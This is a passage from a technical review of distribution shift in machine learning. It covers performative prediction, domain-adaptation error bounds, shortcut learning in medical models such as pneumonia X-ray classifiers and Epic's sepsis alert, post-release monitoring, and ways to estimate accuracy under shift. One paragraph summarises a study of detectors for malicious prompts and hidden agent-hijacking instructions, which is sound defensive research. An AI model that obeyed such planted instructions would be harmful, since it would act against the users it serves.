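Current data can't be used on their own to estimate the second part, as they can the first, because the relevant cases don't exist yet. A developer can reduce the total by fitting current behaviour better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering. A low error after release therefore doesn't prove that a platform understood what its users wanted in the first place.

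A field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya measured one such effect. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built a phone app modelled on lending apps, which use records of calls and texts to decide who gets a loan. They first trained models to predict characteristics such as income from ordinary phone use. Then they offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app classified them in a particular way, such as high earners, and told some of them how the model made its decision.

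Participants changed how they used their phones, altering outgoing messages more readily than incoming ones and cheap texts more readily than expensive calls. When people knew the rule, standard models lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, compared with about 8% for a model designed to anticipate such behaviour. The inputs shifted because people used their phones differently. There was also a concept shift, because sending more texts did not change anyone's income, so the same phone records now corresponded to a different income.

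The experiment paid people to game the model, so it doesn't show how often borrowers do this unprompted. But Björkegren and colleagues cite a case from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a welfare programme. The resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

Performative effects can produce other types of shift. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024) uses the example of lending. If a bank charges more because it forecasts a default, and the higher charge causes more defaults, the result is label shift. If borrowers polish their applications, the inputs change within each class, so good and bad borrowers no longer look as they did in the training data.

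In medicine, a useful model can appear less accurate because doctors act on its predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk each. Doctors treat all of them and prevent half of the expected cases, so 20 patients develop the condition instead of 40. Anyone who compares the predictions with the outcomes without accounting for treatment will conclude that the model predicted twice the true risk.

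*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that releasing a model can also harm patients without any decline in its measured performance. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die, and 30 of them would survive with intensive treatment but only 10 without it. If doctors withhold the treatment because of the prediction, the model's accuracy on this group rises from 70% to 90%, and 20 more people die. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a change in the score after release whether the model did good or harm without also knowing how people responded to it.

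Retraining on recent data, the usual response to a shift, can pass these effects on to the next model. Scottish family doctors could already see version 3 of SPARRA's scores while the records used to train version 4 were being collected. If doctors gave extra care to patients whom version 3 rated as high-risk, and this kept some of them out of hospital, version 4 could underestimate how dangerous their conditions were. If version 4 had then replaced version 3, some of these patients might have lost the care that was keeping them well. The developers describe this as a potential hazard but did not measure its size. They suggested showing doctors the higher of the two scores.

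Repeated retraining sometimes converges. Suppose a road has an 80% chance of a jam when the forecast chance is zero, and each extra point in the forecast keeps enough drivers away to lower the real chance by half a point. A forecast of 80% then leads to a real chance of 40%. If the service uses each result as its next forecast, the sequence runs 80, 40, 60, 50, 55 and approaches 53.3%, the forecast that matches the real chance once published. If each extra point lowered the real chance by more than a point, the forecasts would move away from the matching value. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges if the loss function is sufficiently well behaved and the distribution doesn't react too strongly to changes in the model.

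Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the end point to an echo chamber. The data that result from using a stable model give no reason to change it, but a different model might have had a lower error on the data that would have resulted from its own use.

These effects may also differ between the people in a dataset and everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers an app whose developers have data only on existing users but want to draw conclusions about all potential users. In the paper's worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the score on existing users improves as it becomes a worse guide to performance on the wider population.

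### A limit on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a well-known bound on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. It applies to problems with two possible labels. "Source" means the distribution on which the developer has labelled cases, and "target" means the one the model will face next:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

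A labelled test set can estimate the source error.

The divergence measures how far apart the source and target inputs are for a given class of models, such as all neural networks of a certain design. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of the source inputs and some fraction of the target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs of models. Disagreements can be counted without labels, so the definition involves only the inputs.

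The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the class achieves. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both distributions, so a low source error gives little assurance of a low target error.

The proof takes three steps. If the classifier is wrong on a target case, either the best joint model is also wrong or the two disagree. The classifier's target error is therefore at most the joint model's target error plus the two models' disagreement rate on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. They can disagree on the source only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

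In the example of standing and bedside patients, the source error was 10% and the share of bedside images rose by 30 points. Two models that agreed on every standing patient and disagreed on every bedside patient would therefore disagree 30 points more often on the target. If the class contains such a pair, half the divergence is 30 points. Suppose the best joint model has an error of 3% on each distribution, which makes λ 6%. The bound is then 10 + 30 + 6 = 46%, while the actual target error is 17.5%. The bound is correct, but it is only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing because it allows for the worst pair of models in the class.

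The new definition of disease shows why λ can't be estimated without target labels. The images did not change, so the divergence is zero. But 50 of the 1,000 images now have the opposite label, and any model must be wrong about each of them under one definition or the other. So λ is at least 5%, and it is the only term that reflects the shift. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to rely on a classifier trained on the source.

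The divergence is also hard to estimate. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, much as other researchers later trained networks to identify which dataset an image came from. The easier the two are to tell apart, the larger the divergence. But this method can underestimate the divergence, and the bound requires a figure that is guaranteed to be high enough. Computing such a figure is infeasible even for simple linear models.

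Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds a further term to the bound:

4 √{[2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)] / m}

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of models is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on Amazon product reviews, using linear models with d = 1,601 and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews of each type.

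They left the term out and said that they had too little data for the full bound to give meaningful numbers. The approximate distance still correlated well with the loss from training on one type of product and testing on another, so the bound was more useful as an explanation of what makes a shift harmful than as a guarantee.

Later bounds have had similar problems. Breitholtz and Johansson listed 25 bounds from the literature and found that none of the original papers had calculated its bound in full. They tested four of these bounds on neural networks that classified digits and chest X-rays, using tasks they built to satisfy both covariate shift and overlap. In their basic form, all four gave error limits above 100%.

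Some of these bounds became useful when Breitholtz and Johansson changed the method. The bounds depend on how far training moves a model from a starting point chosen independently of the data used to calculate the bound, so they used part of the training data to choose a better starting point and kept the rest for the calculation. The best bound that needed no target labels then came fairly close to the true error. But it applies to the average of a collection of randomly varied classifiers, not to any particular one, and the calculation assumed that the relative frequency of each input in the two distributions was known. It also requires covariate shift, so a hospital using it would need some other reason to believe that the same image still meant the same thing.

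## How much accuracy do models lose on new data, and why?

The theoretical bounds are a poor guide to how much accuracy models lose in practice. Some models do almost as well on new data as on their test sets, while others do little better than guessing. Much depends on which patterns in the training data a model relies on.

### Many rules fit the same data

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, using a portable machine that leaves a small mark in the corner of the image. In the hospital's collection, 90% of the images that show the disease have the mark, and 90% of the others don't. A rule based on the lungs and a rule based only on the mark are each right 90% of the time. Nothing in the training data favours the lung rule, and the mark is easier to detect.

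The mark rule is a shortcut that relies on an accident of data collection, like calling any animal on green grass a cow. A random split can't reveal this, because the mark is as informative in the test images as in the training images, so both rules score 90%. At a hospital where the mark appears on half the images of ill patients and half the images of healthy ones, the lung rule is still right 90% of the time, but the mark rule is right only 50% of the time.

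Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this problem in real X-rays. They gathered 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH, then tested it on images of other patients from both hospitals and on the Indiana images.

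They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

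The network did better on the pooled images than on either hospital's images alone. In the pooled test, most comparisons are between a patient with pneumonia from Mount Sinai and one without it from NIH, and a model that can tell the hospitals apart will get these right without using any information from the lungs. At the rates above, about 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test come from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from NIH. If a rule ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ties count as half, its AUC is (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and got 0.861.

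A second network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore exaggerates how much worse the network became at reading lungs. The pooled score of 0.931 was misleading, because the network scored about the same in Indiana as it did on Mount Sinai images alone.

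To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the inflated score, Zech and colleagues built five training collections. All five had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but each split the pneumonia cases differently between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
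| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network scored higher on the training hospitals when a patient's hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. The shortcut may also have made the network worse in Indiana, but this is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 0.09.

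A model trained at a single hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so scanner type gave information about the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the visual differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

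Models that read text can have the same weakness. In *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) studied a language model trained to find statements in biology papers that one protein modifies another in a particular way. They fitted a small decision tree to a few surface features, such as the distance between the two protein names. The tree matched the correct labels about equally well in the training and test sets, as expected from a random split. But it matched the model's answers more closely than it matched the correct labels, which suggests that the model relied on such features.

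On the test set, 62.5% of the model's positive answers were correct. When experts checked 30 of its most confident positive answers on new papers, only 6 were correct. Label shift may explain part of the drop, if positive examples are rarer in the new papers.

### Holding out whole datasets

Developers can look for shortcuts by testing a model on data from a source not used in its training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous information or hidden instructions meant to take control of an AI agent. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The classifiers used a language model's internal activity as it processed each prompt.

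In ordinary cross-validation, a developer divides the data at random into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and repeats until each part has served as the test. Using the language model Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's classifier for malicious prompts had an AUC of 0.996 on this test, meaning that it ranked about 4 in 1,000 pairs of malicious and harmless prompts the wrong way round. When Fomin instead trained on all the datasets but one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912, or about 88 wrong pairs in 1,000. Across four language models, the AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

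Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to predict the label. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. But the single-label datasets can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy on datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training.

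Fomin also examined how much weight the classifier gave to individual patterns in the language model's activity. If a pattern reflects something common to most attacks, its weight should stay about the same whichever dataset is left out of training. Depending on the language model, 28% to 44% of the most influential patterns had weights that shrank greatly or changed sign when one of the datasets was left out.

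Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of a type of attack, and the classifier may fail because it has never seen anything similar. The drop therefore reflects both shortcuts and missing coverage. A company that trains on all 18 datasets might see a smaller drop on its customers' prompts, or a larger one if attackers adapt to the classifier. Still, 0.912 is far above chance, so much of what the classifier learned carried over.

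### Benchmarks built from real shifts

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects ten datasets in which the training and test cases differ in ways that arise in practice. For instance, models trained on photographs from some wildlife cameras are tested on photographs from others. Another dataset tests how well models classify land use in satellite images taken later than the training images. A model correctly classified 55.3% of the test images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa, although it was trained on images from both regions.

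The 22.5-point difference doesn't directly measure the loss from a shift, since African images might be harder for any model, perhaps because the categories fit them less well. Comparing this model with one trained on many recent African images would help separate the two explanations.

An average over the ten WILDS datasets would also overstate the usual loss, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance dropped substantially. They considered others, from fields including medicine and education, but left them out because the shift made little difference to performance. This selection suits researchers who want to develop remedies.

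### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, whose medical records software serves more than half of American hospitals, sells a model that regularly updates its estimate of each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The developer of a widely used sepsis prediction model reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63, based on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while sending alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

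The two evaluations measured accuracy differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't clinically meaningful. The gap between 0.63 and the developer's figures therefore reflects both a stricter test and a different hospital, and the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

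A later study of 77,000 adults, also at Michigan, isolated the effect of timing by evaluating the same model with different cut-off points. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives these results:

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

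The researchers suspect that the model picks up doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments in the record. Some of the fall probably occurs because early prediction is harder, since patients show fewer signs then. But a warning system has to work early, and at that stage the model was hardly better than chance.

Testing at another hospital might not reveal this shortcut, because doctors elsewhere also order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis. Zech and colleagues describe a similar case. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung also show the tube that doctors insert to treat it, so a network could learn to detect the tube. It might do well at every hospital and still miss the patients who need a diagnosis, because they don't yet have a tube. So a high score on data from a new place is good evidence of usefulness only if the test is limited to the information available when someone has to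 act.

The sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, soon after its first COVID-19 patients arrived, because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but notes that even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff when many patients are severely ill.

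Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed its use in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The last two columns of the table show the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases and the share of alerts that would be correct at that threshold.

| Health system | AUC | AUC before clinicians acted | Threshold (0–100) | Correct alerts |
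|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

These results are broadly in line with the developer's 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. Performance also remained good when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of recognising sepsis. Most alerts would still be false, and a threshold copied from one hospital could work badly at another. At Michigan, for example, Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases.

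Each site had adjusted the new version to its own past patients before using it, so the study can't show how well the model would work at a hospital that skipped this step, or how much of the improvement came from it. The researchers also followed the developer's advice to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count by then. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

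### Models followed after release

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic, which has released 17 algorithms into its practice, monitors its radiology software. They note that few hospitals have published such experience. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) is a detailed study of four systems at a large healthcare organisation over 18 to 24 months, during which the models and their alert thresholds stayed fixed.

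Besides AUC, Kopanitsa measured calibration, how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 should have the outcome. The calibration slope is 1 when differences between patients' predicted risks are the right size, and below 1 when they are too large. At a slope of 0.7, the real differences in log-odds are 70% as large as the predicted ones.

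| System's task | AUC before release | AUC after six months | Slope before release | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcomes after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The "after six months" figures cover the whole period from then on. In the first six months, AUC fell by only 0.01 for the first three systems, while their calibration slopes fell by 0.09 to 0.13. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have missed this early change. The change matters because a poorly calibrated model can send too many or too few alerts even if it still ranks patients correctly.

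Calibration got worse as more inputs were missing or late, for example because laboratory results weren't ready when the model ran. Changes in patients' demographics were much more weakly associated with calibration. This association with missing or late inputs doesn't prove that they caused the decline. Small declines were likely anyway, because the organisation released only systems that passed its checks, and some models pass partly by luck. The study doesn't name the systems, so its results are hard for outsiders to check.

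Other models have lost less accuracy over time. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong records from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The 2008 model had an AUC of 0.852 and the 2017 model 0.878, so a decade-old model ranked patients almost as well as a recent one. The test used stored records, and calibration could have worsened even though the AUC was stable.

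An average can also hide changes for particular groups. *Emerging algorithmic bias* used 1.7 million cases to study models that were trained on data from 2013 and predicted complications after surgery in US veterans. Between 2014 and 2023, the gaps in performance between groups defined by race and sex changed. Updating the models sometimes narrowed these gaps and sometimes widened them.

There is no reliable figure for how often models degrade. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues which found that models degraded in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations from several fields, but it warns against treating 91% as the share of medical tools that will degrade.

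### A trial in the place of use

Some systems have done well when researchers tested them on the people they were meant to serve. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI support. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

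Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that AI would count as no worse if it raised the rate by less than 20%, and it met that standard. The result doesn't establish that AI lowered the rate.

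A trial like this doesn't need a dataset to stand in for the patients. The women were attending the screening programme in which the software would be used, and the radiologists were doing their usual work. Random assignment made the groups comparable, so differences in who received AI support can't explain the result. But the trial measured how well radiologists did with the software, not how accurate the software was on its own. The radiologists may have corrected some of its mistakes, and those with less experience or time might correct fewer.

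The benefit elsewhere depends on what the software replaces. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares the Swedish trial, where cancer detection rose by 29%, with two other prospective studies. In Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%, from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. In a study that replaced one of two radiologists with AI, detection rose by 4%, which could be due to chance. The review gives a combined estimate of a 13% rise, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise, but advises against using this figure because the studies addressed different questions.

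Detection was also higher with AI in routine screening in Denmark and Germany. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that it rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings in the Danish programme, and was 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it in a German study of 463,094 women. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences may have contributed. Still, similar findings in several countries are better evidence that the benefit extends to new settings than a larger trial in Sweden alone would be. They are weaker evidence for countries with older equipment or no organised screening, and a new version of the software might perform differently.

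### Does more varied training data remove the problem?

Training on data from many places should weaken shortcuts. If a mark in the corner of an X-ray predicts disease at one hospital but not at a hundred others, a model trained on all of them gains little by relying on it.

The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) compared it with a conventional network trained on ImageNet. Both were right on 76.2% of the original ImageNet test images. On the rebuilt test set, CLIP scored 70.1% and the conventional network 64.3%. On sketches of the same categories, they scored 60.2% and 25.2%.

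CLIP differed from the conventional network in several ways, including the number and variety of its training images and its use of captions. To separate the effects of these differences, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues recovered the original captions of more than 400,000 ImageNet images and trained CLIP-style models on them (*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, 2022). These models did no better on new data than ordinary ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy. The researchers concluded that most of CLIP's advantage came from the variety of its images, and little from the captions or the size of the collection.

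Later experiments tested whether CLIP could handle unfamiliar kinds of images or had simply seen more kinds. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2024) removed the web images most similar to those in the test sets from a large training collection, and a model trained on the rest still did well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) reports that accuracy on drawings, paintings and similar images fell sharply when all such images were removed from the training data. Much of the success on sketches therefore depended on having sketches in the training data. Varied training data can cover more of the target population, but it gives little assurance about cases that are still missing.

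Pooling sources can also create new shortcuts, as it did for Zech and colleagues. Their network trained on both hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on one hospital (0.756 and 0.725), so pooling may have helped despite the shortcut, although the small number of pneumonia cases makes the gain uncertain. Equalising the hospitals' pneumonia rates removed the inflation in the pooled test score. For the malicious prompts, Fomin tried balancing the classes and reweighting the examples, but neither closed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

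The wildlife models in WILDS were trained on photographs from more than 200 cameras, with widely varying lighting, angles and backgrounds, but still did substantially worse on photographs from new cameras.

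## Can the loss be predicted or corrected in advance?

Before using the X-ray classifier, a hospital typically has the company's labelled test images and many unlabelled images of its own. Several methods combine the two to estimate how accurate the classifier will be on the hospital's patients. Each assumes that something stays the same between the test set and the hospital, and the estimate can be badly wrong if it doesn't.

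### Reweighting the test images

Suppose half of the hospital's images come from the bedside, compared with 20% of the test images. The hospital can correct the test score by giving each test image a weight:

weight = share of such images at the hospital / share in the test set

Images of standing patients get a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and bedside images get 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The classifier was right on 760 of the 800 standing images and 140 of the 200 bedside images, so

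corrected accuracy = (760 × 0.625 + 140 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 82.5%

This is the accuracy in use from the earlier example, and the hospital found it without labelling any of its own images. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the method, importance weighting, to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, which means that an image of a given kind must have the same chance of showing the disease in both places.

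The correction makes the score less precise, because a few heavily weighted images now decide much of it. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, use a standard formula for the effective sample size, which they express as a share of the sample. As a number of cases, it is:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

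A random sample of 640 images would have a margin of error of 2.9 points. The true margin here is wider, at 3.3 points, because the classifier's results vary most on the bedside images, which have the largest weights. If 90% of the hospital's images came from the bedside, the effective sample size would fall to 246. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) gives an example in which the variance of the weights grows exponentially as the source narrows relative to the target.

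Shimodaira also proposed flattening the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. Taking the square roots of the weights in the X-ray example raises the effective sample size to 900, but the corrected accuracy becomes 86.7%, more than 4 points too high.

Real images differ in more than the patient's location. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that the effective sample size, calculated for the whole population, never rises when the weights include more features. A hospital that also weights by age, scanner and body size will have fewer effective cases, but if it leaves out a feature that affects the diagnosis, the covariate shift assumption may no longer hold.

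Reweighting cannot correct for a group missing from the test set. If 10% of the hospital's patients are children and the test set has none, their weight would be 0.1 divided by zero. If the classifier is 82.5% accurate on adults, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 74% to 84%, depending on how it does on children.

Labels can also be missing for particular kinds of patient, for example if only those whom doctors send for a follow-up scan get a confirmed diagnosis. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) handle this by also dividing each weight by the chance that a patient with the same recorded features gets a label. In tests on intensive care records, their estimates followed the true error more closely than methods that corrected for only the shift or only the missing labels. But Ulichney and Coston note that the available data are not enough to test two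 of their assumptions directly. One is covariate shift, and the other is that, among patients with the same recorded features, those with and without labels have the same outcomes on average.

### Working back to the rate of disease

If the rate of disease has changed but its appearance has not, the hospital can estimate the new rate from the classifier's flags. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones:

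share flagged = 0.9 × prevalence + 0.1 × (1 − prevalence) = 0.1 + 0.8 × prevalence

If the classifier flags 11.6% of the hospital's images, the prevalence is (0.116 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 2%. Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of classes by inverting the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each answer for each true label. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but the matrix must be invertible, and it isn't if the classifier can't tell two classes apart. The original data must also include every class that occurs at the hospital.

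When the disease is rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the true specificity were 91% instead of 90%, the same share of flags would imply a prevalence of 3.2%, and at 89% it would imply 0.8%. The original test had only 800 healthy patients, so its margin of error for specificity is about 2 points. More unlabelled images from the hospital would not reduce that margin.

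Once the hospital knows the prevalence, it can also correct the classifier's probabilities. If a well-calibrated classifier gave an image a 50% chance of disease when 20% of patients were ill, the same image should get about 7.5% when 2% are ill.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested such corrections on 30 medical image tasks. They developed models on balanced data, then changed the class proportions until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Accuracy differed from the development score by up to 18 points for the original models and up to 41 points for recalibrated ones. Weighting each class's error rate by its new prevalence gave reliable estimates, even when the prevalences were slightly wrong. Adjusting the models' probabilities also reduced the expected penalty for wrong decisions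 by 25% on average. Only one of 53 earlier publications that used the same data mentioned recalibration.

Godau and colleagues created these shifts by resampling images, so each disease looked the same before and after, which may not be true at a real hospital. In the earlier example of a new scanner that made the disease faint, the classifier also flagged 11.6% of images. The correction would give a prevalence of 2% and an accuracy of 90%, but the true figures were 20% and 75.6%. Godau and colleagues call validation on data from the new site indispensable.

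### Confidence and agreement

Other methods estimate accuracy from how the model behaves on the new images. Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, and for a calibrated model the average confidence equals the accuracy. But neural networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating accuracy with a confidence threshold in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the test images, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of them. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 82% of images from a new hospital, the method estimates its accuracy there at 82%. Another method trains the same model twice from different random starting points and estimates the error as the share of images on which the two versions disagree. This fails when both versions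 make the same mistakes.

Garg and colleagues compared the estimates with the true accuracy on many datasets. The table shows the average error in percentage points for models calibrated on the source data.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet categories, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from WILDS | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews from WILDS | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
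| Objects of kinds absent from training | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold method was the best of the three on all four, but it was still wrong by 18 points on average on kinds of object that the model had never seen. A hospital with only unlabelled images would struggle to tell which row of the table applied to it.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured how well each method ranked the models on the new data, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no relation. A method counted as effective on a dataset if its correlation exceeded 0.7.

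| New data | Effective methods, out of 10 | Threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, rebuilt test set | 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lymph node tissue from a new hospital | 2 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Chest X-rays of women with disease | 1 | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Earlier studies had mostly used artificial corruptions, on which nearly all the methods did well. The agreement method in the last column assumes that agreement between models follows the same kind of straight line as their accuracy. The lymph node images, from Camelyon17, are a known exception to that linear relation.

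The methods did worst on three datasets of groups for which a shortcut misleads the model. In one set of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond, and their confidence gives no sign of the error. Some of these test sets are small (the one of blond men has 180 images), so chance may account for part of the poor ranking. The benchmark also does not measure errors in percentage points, so a method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would get a perfect score.

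### Two hospitals with the same images

More refined methods still need assumptions. Suppose X-rays differ only in whether they contain a certain shadow, and the classifier flags every image that does. In the original test, 69% of patients with the shadow had the disease, compared with 2.7% of those without it. At a new hospital, 11.6% of images contain the shadow.

| | If label shift holds | If covariate shift holds |
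|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 2% | 10.4% |
| Flags that are correct | 16% | 69% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 94% |

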